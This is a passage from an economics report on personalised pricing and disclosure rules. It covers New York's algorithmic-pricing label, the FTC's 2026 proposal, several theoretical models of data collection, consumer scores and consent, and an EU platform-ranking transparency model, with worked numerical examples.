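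This warning takes the seller's data collection as fixed, which is reasonable in the opaque regime, where the seller always collects everything. In the transparent regime, the same formulas imply that if the cost of disguise falls from 0.6 to 0.3, the seller cuts its scope from 69% to 34% to keep buyers from disguising themselves. Consumer surplus then rises from 0.842 to 0.874, even though nobody uses a disguise. A programme to teach disguise would therefore be safer in a market that already had a disclosure rule.

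It is unclear how difficult disguise is in practice, and Li and Li's examples of it are anecdotes. The survey experiment by Bó and colleagues provides some evidence that the difficulty varies by market.

Li and Li also solve a version in which demand varies continuously between a low and a high extreme. High-demand buyers then imitate a range of low-demand types, because if they all imitated the lowest type, the seller would become suspicious and raise the price for that type. People with middling demand pay the highest prices, because disguise would not save them enough to be worth the cost. In numerical examples, consumer surplus can still rise with the cost of disguise, and profit is still highest when the seller collects only some of the data.

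### Why the purchase-history model gives the opposite result

Secrecy hurts the seller in both models because buyers do not believe its promises, but buyers' suspicion earns them a discount in only one. In the purchase-history model of Li and colleagues, buyers see the first price before they decide whether to hold back, so the seller lowers that price when buyers are suspicious. Disclosure removes this discount. In Li and Li's model, there is only one sale, and the seller sets its prices after buyers have decided whether to disguise themselves. The seller has no earlier price to cut, so suspicious buyers spend on disguise instead.

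Self-protection also affects other buyers differently. Holding back lowers the first price for everybody, while disguise raises the price for honest low-demand buyers.

The two models also assume different demand. In the purchase-history model, disclosure ends sales to people who would not pay 1/2, whereas in Li and Li's model everyone already buys something at the single price. If no buyers disguise themselves, personalised prices in Li and Li's model don't change the total quantity sold but shift some of it from high-demand buyers to low-demand ones, who value the extra units less. Collecting less data therefore raises consumer surplus even if buyers save nothing on disguise.

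In Li and Li's model, the seller chooses how much data to collect and collects it for free, whereas in the purchase-history model the seller either pays a fixed amount to track everyone or doesn't track at all. This difference seems less important, because disclosure also hurts forward-looking buyers in the purchase-history model when tracking is free.

In Li and Li's model, disclosure gives the seller a reason to collect less data only if buyers can falsify their data, not merely hide them. If buyers can only hide their data, the seller collects everything even when buyers can see how much it collects. Low-demand buyers have no reason to hide from a seller that would offer them a price of 1, so the seller takes a missing record as a sign of high demand and charges 1.5. High-demand buyers therefore gain nothing by hiding.

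### Scores that consumers cannot see

A law could also require firms to show each consumer the information that affects their own price. Data brokers sell scores that summarise a person's spending power or value as a customer. Unlike credit scores, these are not available to the people they describe. Bonatti and Cisternas (2019) find in *Consumer Scores and Price Discrimination* that hiding such scores can raise average prices.

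In their model, a consumer buys from a succession of firms, each of which sets its price using a score based on imperfect records of the consumer's past purchases. The ratchet effect applies here too, so consumers who understand the scores buy less, and firms charge less on average. Consumers with a high average willingness to pay can benefit overall because they buy many units, and may gain more from the lower average price than they lose from price discrimination.

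These gains depend heavily on consumers seeing their scores. A consumer who knows their score can recognise when a price is too high for it and cut back. If the score is hidden, the consumer can infer it only from the price. A high price suggests a high score and, because scores change slowly, high prices in future. A consumer who expects high prices also expects to buy little, so lowering those prices would benefit them less. They therefore have less reason to hold back now, and a price rise reduces their purchases by less than it would if they knew their score.

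As a result, a firm loses fewer sales when it raises its price. A seller facing demand of a − bp charges a/(2b), so if b falls from 1 to 0.9 and a stays the same, the price rises by about 11%. In the full model, firms also make their prices more responsive to the score, which gives consumers a new reason to buy less. Even so, average prices are higher and consumer surplus is lower than when scores are visible. In an early draft, *Ratings-Based Price Discrimination* (2017), Bonatti and Cisternas report simulations in which hiding the scores also raises firms' profits. These firms would have a reason to resist disclosure, unlike Li and Li's seller, which would welcome it.

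Consumers who know that hidden scores exist can do worse than consumers who have never heard of them. *Consumer Scores and Price Discrimination* (2022), a post on the New York Fed's blog Liberty Street Economics, concludes that awareness of price discrimination and access to one's score work best together, and that either without the other may be harmful. Merely telling consumers that a firm uses scores gives them awareness without access. The model leaves out any benefit that data might have apart from pricing, such as better product recommendations, and gives consumers no rival seller to choose when they buy.

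### Consent when sellers compete

Li and Li expect their results to carry over to competing sellers, but leave a formal analysis to later research. Kim, Cui and Zhu (2025), in *Behavior-Based Pricing Under Informed Privacy Consent*, study competition under a law that goes beyond disclosure by requiring firms to ask customers for permission before tracking their purchases. In their model, two firms sell over two periods, and customers weigh the risk of a data breach, the prices they expect later, the value of personalised products and any reward for agreeing. Overall consumer surplus falls, even after counting the rewards and the better products, and both firms earn more than they would by charging everyone the same price.

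Requiring consent weakens the competition for customers. When two firms can both track purchases, each can offer a discount to people who bought from its rival. Earlier research reviewed by Li and colleagues found that this poaching lowers both firms' profits. Under a consent rule, some people opt out, which makes poaching harder. This is probably because a firm cannot tell whether someone without a record bought from its rival or from itself, so a discount meant for the rival's customers would also go to some of its own. Opting out may make sense for each person who does it, but it reduces the pressure on firms to lower prices for others.

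This kind of harm can occur without competition. Chen, an economist at Nanjing University of Finance and Economics, compares a consumer who can opt out of having their purchase history recorded with one who cannot. Being able to opt out raises the seller's profit and total welfare but lowers expected consumer surplus. However, Chen assumes that when there are several equilibria, the one best for the seller occurs, and consumers might do better in another.

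Giving consumers more control can also help them. In *Voluntary Disclosure and Personalized Pricing* (2019), each consumer fully controls what a seller learns about them. A consumer can reveal only that the most they would pay falls within a broad range, and the seller may then offer a discount to everyone in that range. When there are several sellers, disclosure also makes them compete harder. The paper constructs equilibria, for one seller and for several, in which no consumer is worse off than without personalised pricing. The customers in Kim and colleagues' paper can only accept or refuse tracking of their purchases.

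## New York's price label and the FTC's proposal

Since November 2025, New York has required sellers to label certain prices "THIS PRICE WAS SET BY AN ALGORITHM USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA." Shoppers can't tell from the label whether the algorithm raised or lowered the price, or what data it used. In August 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) proposed a fuller nationwide disclosure. Retailers warn that shoppers will lose discounts because of such notices, while consumer groups want more than a notice.

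### The New York law

New York enacted the Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act on 9 May 2025 as part of a budget bill, according to the National Retail Federation's *NRF v. James Appellants brief and special appendix* (2026). The Act applies to any business that uses an algorithm and personal data to set the price of a specific good or service for a consumer in New York. Personal data means any data that could reasonably be linked to a particular consumer or device, so a purchase history and an item left in an online basket both count. The business must display a disclosure label on or near the price, at the same time and in the same medium.

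The exemptions cover insurers, certain financial institutions, and sellers that offer existing subscribers less than their contract price. Taxi and ride-hailing companies can use pick-up and drop-off locations to calculate a fare from distance and time without having to show the label.

Only the state's Attorney General can enforce the Act, so consumers cannot sue under it. According to the New York Attorney General's *Brief for Appellee* (2026), the Attorney General first sends the seller a letter that identifies the violation and sets a deadline for fixing it. If the violation continues, the Attorney General can ask a court to order compliance and impose penalties of up to $1,000 per violation. A seller that waits for a letter before complying therefore seems to risk little.

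The label also covers less than the public debate might suggest. One of the Attorney General's examples is Orbitz steering Mac users towards more expensive hotels, but a site that changes which hotels a customer sees while charging everyone the same for each room has not personalised any price and would not need the label.

### The retailers' lawsuit

The National Retail Federation, the world's largest retail trade association, sued on 2 July 2025, arguing that the label violates the First Amendment's free-speech protection by making retailers publish a misleading statement about themselves. Enforcement was on hold until Judge Jed Rakoff dismissed the suit that October, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Now Enforceable in New York* (2025). The Act took effect on 10 November, as reported in MediaPost's *New York AG Urges Court To Uphold Algorithmic Pricing Law*.

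Rakoff applied a lenient test from *Zauderer*, a 1985 Supreme Court case, for laws that make businesses disclose factual and uncontroversial information. Such a law stands if it is reasonably related to a legitimate government interest and does not unduly burden speech. The federation wants a stricter test, under which New York would have to show that the label directly addresses a real harm and compels no more speech than necessary.

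The two sides disagree most about how shoppers will read the label. The National Retail Federation accepts that the label is literally true, but says that many people will take "personal data" to mean medical records or Social Security numbers, and will assume that the algorithm raised their price. The New York Attorney General replies that nobody is likely to think a shop used medical records to price grilling tools, and that retailers can add an explanation.

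The federation appealed on 31 October 2025. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's web page on the case, *National Retail Federation v. James* (2025), lists the appeal as pending, and the court does not appear to have ruled. A win for the retailers might not end the label, because it could send the case back to the lower court, where the federation hopes to present a survey of how the public understands the wording.

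### What the FTC would require

The *Federal Trade Commission’s Proposed Enforcement Policy Statement Regarding Personalized Pricing* (2026), dated 19 August, says a seller should disclose that a price is personalised, the basis for personalising it, and the types of data used. An adequate notice might say that the price is based on the shopper's estimated willingness to pay, worked out from earlier purchases through the same account. The FTC thinks it would probably be misleading to say only that a price was "specially selected".

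The duty applies where consumers reasonably expect that a price will not depend on their personal data. The FTC includes supermarket shelves and ordinary product pages, but not insurance or credit, where prices have to reflect individual risk. It also accepts that a ride may cost more in a neighbourhood where demand is high.

Whether a New York seller needs the label depends on how it sets prices, whereas the FTC's test depends on what buyers expect. As more shoppers learn that a type of shop personalises its prices, it becomes harder to argue that they expect a uniform price there. The duty under the FTC's proposal could therefore shrink as the practice spreads, even though knowing that personalised pricing is common would not tell shoppers how a particular seller had set their price.

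The legal basis is Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive practices. An omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to their decision. The FTC argues that personalisation matters because a shopper who knew about it could use private browsing, shop elsewhere or decide not to buy.

A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh. The FTC says a higher price can be such an injury, and that a seller can provide any benefits of personalised pricing without hiding it. The second claim depends on how sellers respond to disclosure. If they abandon discounts, as the retailers predict, disclosure would eliminate some of those benefits.

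The FTC gives seven examples of practices that would raise concerns without adequate disclosure, and all of them involve higher prices. In one, a hotel charges a guest more because it infers from its data that the guest is travelling to a funeral. In another, a ride-hailing company charges a customer more for having no rival app installed. In a third, a retailer raises the price of home-security cameras for someone identified in court filings as a recent crime victim.

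The statement would not bind businesses or the FTC itself, and the agency would still have to prove a violation of existing law in each case. Congress has not given it the power to ban personalised pricing in all circumstances. The FTC voted 2-0 to request comments.

### Reactions to the proposal

The FTC extended the comment deadline to 25 September 2026, according to DLA Piper's *FTC seeks comment on proposed enforcement policy statement regarding personalized pricing* (2026). The House Oversight Committee (2026), which is investigating personalized pricing, praised the effort to promote transparency. Consumer Reports also welcomed the draft, but said that nobody should pay more for groceries because a company knows their income, household or movements. A notice would not remove that objection, which is to the prices themselves. Truth in Advertising joined other consumer advocates in a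 comment to the FTC and summed up its position in the title of a blog post, *With Personalized Pricing, Disclosure Is a Start, But Not a Finish Line* (2026).

The technology trade group NetChoice asked the FTC to withdraw the proposal, saying the agency lacks evidence of a widespread problem (MediaPost, *NetChoice To FTC*, 2026). Advertising groups predicted "confusion and uncertainty" (MediaPost, *FTC Personalized Pricing Disclosure Too Vague, Ad Industry Says*, 2026).

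NetChoice has a point about the evidence, since the FTC itself says that little is known about how widely businesses use personalised pricing, and that its effects on consumers are unclear. On 28 October, the FTC (2026) ordered nine airlines, ride-sharing companies and food-delivery firms to provide information for a study of it. On 5 October, *Personalized Pricing Scrutiny Expands as FTC Previews Activity*, by the law firm Wiley, still described the policy statement as proposed, and the FTC does not appear to have finalised it since.

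### Would a label end discounts?

The National Retail Federation says its members use customer data mainly to offer discounts. A department store that wants to clear a line of shoes might cut the price for people who put a pair in their basket but did not buy it. Other shops offer discounts to first-time visitors. The federation fears that shoppers who see the label will suspect a trick and abandon the purchase. A retailer that lost enough sales this way could avoid the label by charging everyone the same price, and people who buy only at a discount would lose out.

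The map seller from the start of this report, knowing only whether each buyer's valuation is above or below 1/2, charges 1/2 to buyers above and 1/4 to buyers below. This earns 0.3125, compared with 0.25 at a single price. If the label appears beside both prices and drives away the same share of buyers at each, the seller returns to a single price once that share exceeds 20%. Consumer surplus then falls to 0.125, from 0.156 before the label.

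The result changes if the label appears only beside the discounted price. People offered a price of 1/4 would not have paid 1/2, so the seller loses nothing by keeping the offer, no matter how many of them the label deters. The retailers' argument is stronger if shoppers who pay the ordinary price also see the label, or if discounts go to people who would have bought anyway. The Act seems unclear on whether sellers must show the label to shoppers who were assessed by the algorithm for a discount but did not get one.

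Four small retailers supported the lawsuit with statements about their pricing, and at least three said they had never used customer data to raise a price. Even if that is true, their customers may pay more than they would without the data, because a seller that plans to give discounts can start from a higher list price.

Suppose the map seller can instead tell from its data whether a buyer's valuation is above or below 3/4. The most profitable prices are 3/4 for the upper group and 3/8 for the lower one. The seller can call 3/4 its ordinary price and 3/8 a discount, so nobody pays more than the ordinary price. Without the data, though, the seller would have charged everyone 1/2.

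| Pricing | Prices | Profit | Consumer surplus | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single price | 1/2 | 0.250 | 0.125 | 0.375 |
| Data separate buyers at 1/2 | 1/2 and 1/4 | 0.313 | 0.156 | 0.469 |
| Data separate buyers at 3/4 | 3/4 and 3/8 | 0.328 | 0.102 | 0.430 |

In the last row, 60% of buyers pay less than the single price, but consumer surplus is lower because the other 40% each lose 1/4. If a label made this seller give up personalised pricing, consumer surplus would rise, but most of its customers would lose a discount. Total welfare would fall because some of them would stop buying.

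A weaker reaction to the label would harm consumers more. If the label put off 15% of buyers at each price, this seller would keep its personalised prices, and consumer surplus would fall from 0.102 to 0.086. The loss would be smaller if the buyers who were put off could buy something similar elsewhere.

### Who would lose in practice

The best-known field evidence on personalised prices shows a similar pattern. For *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare* (2023), Jean-Pierre Dubé and Sanjog Misra worked with ZipRecruiter, which charges employers to advertise jobs. They charged new customers random prices to learn how different kinds of customer responded. They then used machine learning on the results to set a personalised price for each customer, and tested those prices in the field.

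The company had been charging too little to maximise its profit. Moving to the most profitable single price would raise expected profit by 55%. Personalised prices would raise it by a further 19%, for a total gain of 86% over the old price. Compared with the most profitable single price, personalisation lowered total consumer surplus, but more than 60% of customers benefited.

If a label ended personalised pricing at this company, most customers would therefore lose, but the rest would gain more in total than those customers lost. The company would not return to its old price, because it could still use what it had learned about average demand. Given the 19% figure, the company would keep its personalised prices unless the label reduced its sales by more than about 16%. This assumes that the label would drive away the same share of every kind of customer and that serving a customer costs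 almost nothing.

These customers were employers buying a subscription from one company, so the percentages may not apply to shoppers buying food or clothes. As the FTC notes, Dubé and Misra say the effect on consumers depends on the data available to firms. The two versions of the map example differ for the same reason.

The two main studies the retailers cite are less relevant because they concern prices that respond to changing demand, which need not involve personal data. One found that total welfare in airline markets was higher when prices changed over time than when they were uniform, and the other found that a pricing algorithm lowered average prices for restaurant deliveries. The National Retail Federation also cites a 2018 OECD background paper that deals directly with personalised pricing and says it often benefits consumers.

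Surplus figures don't show why some people are willing to pay more. People who respond strongly to prices may have little money, or they may have more time to shop around. The FTC's examples describe people who can't easily refuse a high price, such as someone who can't leave home to buy food or who needs a ride to hospital in an emergency. A single price would protect them at the expense of people who now receive discounts, and consumer surplus doesn't measure whether that trade-off is fair.

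Competition could also change the result. The FTC cites work by Andrew Rhodes and Jidong Zhou, who found that consumers can be worse off when only some companies in a market personalise prices than when all or none do. A label might produce this mix if it led small shops to give up personalised pricing while large platforms kept it.

### Could retailers explain their discounts?

In response to the fear of lost discounts, the New York Attorney General says a shop can write its own explanation next to the label. For example, a shop that gives first-time visitors 10% off can say so. If most honest discounters did this, shoppers would have reason to suspect a label with no explanation, and sellers that charged captive customers more would find it harder to pass for discounters.

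But "10% off" is informative only if the shopper knows what the price would have been without the data. The map seller that charges 3/4 and 3/8 could truthfully advertise "half off." The FTC's proposal would help a little, because the seller would also have to say that it bases its prices on estimated willingness to pay.

The National Retail Federation suggests a narrower rule that would require a disclosure only when a seller uses certain kinds of data to increase prices. The label would then always indicate a higher price, so shoppers would not mistake a discount for a surcharge. Similarly, American credit law requires lenders to notify people when information in a credit report leads to a refusal or a higher price. But the federation's rule would need to define an increase, and a seller that chooses its own list price could present almost any personalised price as a discount.

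### What people do when they are told

Both sides assume that shoppers will react to the label. If shoppers ignore it, retailers lose no sales and have no reason to drop their discounts, but the label also doesn't help shoppers avoid high prices.

A laboratory experiment in Ireland and Chile suggests that many people might ignore such a disclosure. *The Effects of Online Disclosure about Personalised Pricing on Consumers* (OECD, 2021) reports that disclosures had only limited effects on participants' ability to recognise and understand personalised pricing, and no significant effect on what they bought. In a deception case, the FTC has to show that the missing information was likely to affect consumers' decisions, so a seller could cite this finding against it. The FTC could reply that participants had failed to understand the notices, so the experiment shows little about what people would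 do if they understood them.

Porat's gift-card experiment found a much stronger response, but its participants read a notice that buying now might change later prices. The New York label does not mention future prices, so it gives shoppers less reason to avoid buying.

The label also does little to help shoppers change their data. In the experiment by Bó, Chen and Hakimov, participants manipulated their answers more successfully when the questions were closely related to the product, but a New York shopper learns only that some data mattered, not which data. The FTC's version would name the types of data, which would make it easier for shoppers to correct errors and to disguise themselves. The FTC counts private browsing as a benefit to the people who use it, but in Li and Li's model, disguise can raise prices for honest low-demand buyers.

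More detail might also make shoppers angrier. The FTC cites an experiment by Anna Priester and colleagues (2020), in which people rated prices based on individual data as less fair than prices based on broader customer groups. Shoppers who consider a price unfair may still buy. But if they act on that judgement, the FTC's notice could threaten discounts more than New York's label does, particularly at shops that use detailed data for harmless reasons.

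### From labels to bans

New York's legislature voted to go beyond disclosure on 4 June 2026, when it passed the One Fair Price Act. The bill would ban the use of personal data to set individual prices but allow coupons, loyalty programmes and standard promotions, according to the law firm Olshan. It would also require sellers to disclose any use of automated pricing. The law firm Clark Hill (2026) expected Governor Kathy Hochul to wait until after the November election to act on the bill, and said changes were likely before she signed it.

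New York City's consumer protection commissioner, Sam Levine, argued that the state's disclosure rule did not adequately address the harm from personalised pricing, according to *Personalized Pricing Scrutiny Expands as FTC Previews Activity*. The City Council approved a ban by a large majority in November 2026, as reported in Law360's *NYC Becomes 2nd City To Ban Data-Driven Pricing*. In *New York City Becomes the Latest City to Ban Surveillance Pricing*, the privacy group EPIC then urged the mayor to sign the ban. Seattle's council had earlier approved a narrower ban that applies to grocery chains with at least 20 shops and permits loyalty programmes.

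The exceptions for discounts answer the retailers' main objection but bring back the list-price problem. If a seller may give personal discounts but not personal surcharges, it can raise the list price and offer a coupon to everyone except the people it wants to charge more. How well a ban prevents this depends on whether sellers can use personal data to decide who gets a coupon. A discount that any customer can claim by joining a program is harder to use this way, because the people the seller wants to charge more can join too.

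### Measuring the effect of the label

No published study appears to have measured prices, discounts or purchases in New York since the label was introduced. The most direct test would use transaction records from retailers that sell in both New York and neighbouring states, and compare how prices changed for customers in each after 10 November 2025. The records should start before May 2025, in case retailers changed their pricing when the Act passed.

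Suppose personal discounts fell from 30% to 22% of orders in New York, and from 30% to 28% in New Jersey. The label would account for a drop of about 6 percentage points if the two states would otherwise have followed the same trend. Comparing the states in the same months also avoids mistaking ordinary holiday sales for an effect of the law.

Measuring discounts alone would not be enough, because a retailer that stops personalising prices may also lower its list price. The study would have to record what each customer paid and how many visitors left without buying. It should also report results separately for people who used to receive discounts and those who did not, because the retailers' argument is mainly about the first group. If the retailers are right, that group would pay more or buy less in New York, with no similar change across the border.

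If a retailer responded to the Act by changing its prices nationwide, customers in New Jersey would be affected too, and the comparison would understate the effect. Researchers could check for this by comparing retailers that make most of their sales in New York with those that make few there. They would also have to record which retailers display the label. If hardly any do, unchanged prices would show only that the law is poorly enforced.

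To isolate shoppers' reaction to the label, a retailer could run an experiment outside New York, keeping its prices the same and randomly showing visitors no notice, the New York sentence, or a fuller notice like the one the FTC proposes. The difference in sales would show whether the label drives away close to 16% to 20% of buyers, the loss at which dropping personalised prices becomes worthwhile in the examples above. If the retailer also varied its prices at random, as ZipRecruiter did, a researcher could estimate the consumer surplus lost with those sales.

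The New York comparison will become harder if the city's ban takes effect. Shoppers there would see fewer labelled prices, and the label's effect would be harder to separate from the ban's. The best evidence would come from the months before the ban, and retailers already have those records.

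## A shopping platform that must reveal how it ranks products

A platform can profit from personal data without changing any price, by choosing which product each shopper sees first. New York's label does not cover this, but European law requires platforms to explain how they rank products. *Algorithm Transparency and Search Manipulation* (Boleslavsky, Jungbauer and Shadmehr, 2026) models a platform that earns more on one product than on another. In the model, a transparent ranking never hurts the platform but can help or harm buyers, depending mainly on how likely the more profitable product is to suit them.

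### What European law requires

Article 27 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, covers recommender systems, the programs that choose or order what each user sees, such as those that rank products on a shopping site. *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, published by Prighter, reproduces the article. It requires a platform to state its system's main parameters in its terms and conditions, in plain language, along with any options users have to change them. These parameters must explain why the platform suggests certain information and include the most significant criteria.

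The duty applies to smaller platforms as well as very large ones (Verfassungsblog, 2023). But it does not apply to search engines, and platforms need not list every parameter, according to Freshfields' *DSA decoded 10 algorithmic transparency under the DSA*.

Article 5 of the 2019 Platform-to-Business Regulation does cover search engines. They must publish the main parameters that determine their ranking and explain how payment affects it. The law firm Pinsent Masons says the two articles overlap, but the Digital Services Act mainly protects consumers, whereas the older law's ranking rules protect only the businesses that sell through a platform.

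Article 5 may be repealed. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. Rijo (2026) reports in *Explaining Digital Omnibus* that it would repeal most of the Platform-to-Business Regulation because the Digital Services Act has made much of it redundant. The industry group CCIA Europe (2026) wants the Commission to confirm the repeal. One obstacle, according to Göhsl (2026) in *The EU May Repeal P2B Regulation as Part of Its Digital Omnibus*, is that the Digital Markets Act relies on the regulation to define services such as search engines.

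*Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026), a June note from the Council of the EU, describes a compromise text that would keep some of the regulation and review it every three years. It is unclear whether the compromise would keep Article 5. Repealing Article 5 would matter most for search engines, since Article 27 does not cover them.

The member states agreed their position on the package on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). The European Parliament will probably not settle its position until February 2027 (Cornelißen, *Daten-Omnibus*, 2026), and the two sides must then negotiate. Both ranking duties therefore remain in force for now.

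Regulators have made little use of the older law, which BDK Advokati's *P2B Regulation has teeth* describes as dormant for most of its six years. In November 2025, the Italian regulator ordered Refurbed, an online marketplace, to change its terms and conditions, and in January 2026 Booking changed its terms to meet a French regulator's deadline. Neither case shows whether shoppers choose better when they know how a platform ranks products. Budzinski and Karg (2022), in *Algorithmic Search and Recommender Systems in the Digital Services Act*, criticised the EU for relying mainly on transparency to deal with distorted competition and ideological bias in rankings.

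### The model

Suppose the platform offers two products, A and B, to a buyer who will buy exactly one of them. Buyers already know B, which is worth 0.6 to each of them after subtracting its price. A is new to them, and is worth 1 to a buyer it suits and nothing to anyone else. The platform earns a higher commission on A, so it wants to sell A as often as possible. It can tell from its data whether A suits a particular buyer, but the buyer knows only the probability that it does.

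The buyer sees one product first and can either buy it or go on to look at the other, which takes time and effort worth 0.2. A buyer who looks at both can buy either. With probability 0.7, looking at A reveals whether it suits the buyer, for example through reviews or a detailed description. Otherwise, the buyer learns nothing.

One buyer in five cannot search, perhaps for lack of time, and buys whatever is ranked first. Boleslavsky and colleagues call these buyers captives and the others searchers, and the platform cannot tell the two groups apart.

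Putting a product first steers buyers towards it, because captives take it and searchers have to spend 0.2 to get past it. It can also inform buyers if the platform uses its information about a buyer to decide which product comes first.

A searcher who sees A first and learns nothing from looking at it can move on to B, for a payoff of 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. Stopping at A is therefore better if A has more than a 0.4 chance of suiting them.

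A searcher who sees B first needs a higher chance that A suits them before they will look at it, because B is already worth 0.6 to them. That chance must be at least 0.655. At 0.655, they get 1 with probability 0.655. With probability 0.241, they find that A does not suit them and go back to B, which adds 0.145. The total is 0.8, or 0.6 after subtracting the search cost, which is the same as they would get by stopping at B.

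### Why an opaque ranking puts A first

In the opaque regime, buyers see which product comes first but not how the platform chose it. Suppose A suits 300 buyers out of 1,000. The platform promises to show A first to all 300 of them and to 450 of the others, and B first to the remaining 250. If buyers believe this, anyone who sees A first concludes that the probability it suits them is 300/750, or 0.4, which is just high enough for a searcher to stop searching.

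But the platform would then gain by secretly showing A first to the remaining 250 too. The captives among them would buy A, and so would searchers who learned nothing from looking at it. Buyers could not detect this, so they don't believe the promise, just as they don't believe a seller's promise not to track purchases.

The platform therefore shows A first to everyone, so buyers learn nothing from its position. Captives buy A. Searchers still think A suits them with probability 0.3, so they buy it only if they discover that it does, and otherwise go on to B. The platform sells A to 36.8% of buyers, made up of all the captives (20% of buyers) and some of the searchers (16.8%).

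### How a visible ranking persuades buyers

In the transparent regime, buyers know the rule that decides which product comes first. The platform can no longer secretly depart from that rule, so it can use the rule to change what buyers believe. If A suits buyers with probability 0.4 or more, the platform puts A first for everyone, as before, because searchers stop and buy A even if they learn nothing about it. Below 0.4, the platform uses one of two designs.

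In a good-news ranking, which Boleslavsky and colleagues call positive sorting, first place makes a buyer think better of the product. In the opaque regime, buyers would not believe the platform's promise to rank this way. With disclosure, someone who sees B first knows that A does not suit them and buys B at once. Someone who sees A first stops there unless they discover that it does not suit them. The ranking ends search wherever possible, and the platform sells A to 49.8% of buyers.

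In a bad-news ranking, or negative sorting, first place makes a buyer think worse of the product. Suppose A suits only 100 of 1,000 buyers. The platform shows B first to all 100 of them and to 53 of the other 900. The remaining 847 see A first and know that it does not suit them. The captives among them buy it anyway, and the searchers go on to B. A suits about 65% of the 153 buyers who see B first, which is just enough to make the searchers among them look at A. They then buy A unless they discover that it does not suit them. Under this design, every searcher looks at both products.

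Captives buy whatever comes first, but searchers can be persuaded to look further. The platform therefore shows A, its more profitable product, first to most buyers, which keeps most of its sales to captives. It shows B first to the rest, even though A suits them, to persuade some searchers to take a chance on A.

In this market, a good-news ranking would sell A to only 16.6% of buyers, compared with 25.6% if the platform always put A first and 26.2% with the bad-news ranking. To make first place a good enough sign, the platform could show A first to only 250 of 1,000 buyers. As the probability that A suits a buyer rises, the good-news ranking improves faster than the bad-news ranking, and overtakes it when that probability reaches about 0.193.

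The platform uses the bad-news ranking only because it cannot tell captives from searchers. If it could, it would always show A first to captives and use a good-news ranking for searchers. With more detailed data about how patient or busy buyers are, the platform would therefore drop the harmful design, at least in this model.

### What buyers gain and lose

The paper's formulas give the following results for the example. A payoff is the product's value to the buyer minus any search cost, and consumer surplus is the average payoff across captives and searchers.

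| Chance that A suits the buyer | Regime | Ranking | Buyers who end up with A | Captive's payoff | Searcher's payoff | Consumer surplus per buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Opaque | A always first | 25.6% | 0.100 | 0.442 | 0.374 |
| 0.1 | Transparent | Bad news | 26.2% | 0.092 | 0.431 | 0.363 |
| 0.3 | Opaque | A always first | 36.8% | 0.300 | 0.526 | 0.481 |
| 0.3 | Transparent | Good news | 49.8% | 0.450 | 0.576 | 0.551 |

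When the chance that A suits a buyer is 0.3, the whole gain comes from the quarter of buyers who now see B first. A suits none of them. Captives in this group get a product worth 0.6 instead of one worth nothing, and searchers get B without spending 0.2 to reach it. Buyers who see A first do no better than before. Some searchers now stop at A instead of going on to B, but the two choices are worth the same to them because A now has a 0.4 chance of suiting them.

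When the chance is 0.1, captives lose because the ranking keeps A from the people it suits. Out of 1,000 captives, 100 used to get a product worth 1, for a total of 100. Now 153 get a product worth 0.6, for a total of about 92.

Searchers who see A first under the bad-news ranking do no worse than before, since they would have searched on to B anyway. Those who see B first bear the loss. The platform gives them just enough reason to look at A, so they average 0.6, the same as if they had bought B immediately. If they had seen A first, they would have averaged about 0.675, because most of those A suits would have found that out without searching further.

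Searchers can gain from a bad-news ranking because they learn something about A before they inspect it, which is more useful when inspection reveals little. In the example, they gain if inspecting A reveals its fit with probability below about 0.46. If that probability is 0.4 instead of 0.7, transparency raises a searcher's payoff from 0.424 to 0.427 but lowers a captive's from 0.100 to 0.081. Consumer surplus still falls slightly. Boleslavsky and colleagues show that captives lose whenever the platform uses a bad-news ranking.

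The effect on buyers changes abruptly when the chance that A suits them reaches about 0.193, where the platform switches designs. Transparency lowers consumer surplus by about 0.021 per buyer just below that point and raises it by about 0.145 just above. A regulator would therefore find it hard to predict the effect for any one product. Over many products, though, the gains could easily outweigh the losses. If the chance were spread evenly from 0 to 0.4 across a platform's products, transparency would raise consumer surplus by about 0.033 per buyer on average.

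If the two sellers earn the same margin on each sale before paying the commission, total welfare moves in the same direction as consumer surplus. Every buyer buys one product, so the sellers and the platform together earn the same margin whichever product the buyer chooses, and the commission only affects how they split it. Total welfare then falls by 0.011 per buyer when the chance is 0.1 and rises by 0.070 when it is 0.3.

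### Recommendations alongside the ranking

Many shopping sites also recommend products, for example with a badge or a message that names the best choice for a particular shopper. Boleslavsky and colleagues add such recommendations to the model and find that making them transparent can cancel what buyers gain from a transparent ranking.

When A suits 30% of buyers, the platform recommends A to 750 of every 1,000 people, the same 750 who saw it first under the good-news ranking, and recommends B to the other 250. But it now ranks A first for everyone. Buyers get their information from the recommendation rather than the ranking, so the platform can use first place solely to steer them toward A.

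Captives buy A whatever the recommendation, and their payoff falls from 0.450 back to 0.300. Searchers who are recommended B must spend 0.2 to reach it, so searchers' average payoff returns to 0.526. The platform does even better, selling A to 54.8% of buyers.

When A suits only 10% of buyers, the same change protects buyers. The platform no longer needs to put B first to interest searchers in A, so it drops the bad-news ranking. Payoffs return to 0.100 for captives and 0.442 for searchers, while the share of buyers who get A rises to 31.6%. Extending the duty to recommendations therefore undoes both the harm and the benefit of a transparent ranking.

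An opaque recommendation has no such effect, because the platform would want to recommend A to everyone and buyers would learn to ignore the recommendation. The law's effect on buyers therefore depends on whether it makes recommendations believable. Boleslavsky and colleagues note that current European rules do not exclude recommendation algorithms, so they may already separate the two functions.

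They propose a rule that a platform must make any product it recommends easy to inspect and buy. The platform could not recommend B while putting A first, so it would have to inform buyers through the ranking again. That would restore the gain when A suits 30% of buyers. The drawback, implied by their other results, is that the rule would also bring back the bad-news ranking for products that suit very few people.

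### What buyers need to understand

In the model, a transparent ranking is one that every buyer fully understands. Article 27 requires much less. Both designs use the same two parameters, how well a product suits the buyer and how much commission it earns. A platform could list these truthfully under either design, and a shopper who read the list would not know whether first place was a good sign or a bad one. To explain why a product comes first, the platform would also have to say whether each parameter raises or lowers a product's rank, and few platforms would want to disclose that they favor products that do not suit the buyer.

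Some shoppers will also never open the terms and conditions. Suppose some searchers ignore the disclosure and keep the same view of A whichever product comes first. The following results are calculated from the model's formulas and do not appear in the paper.

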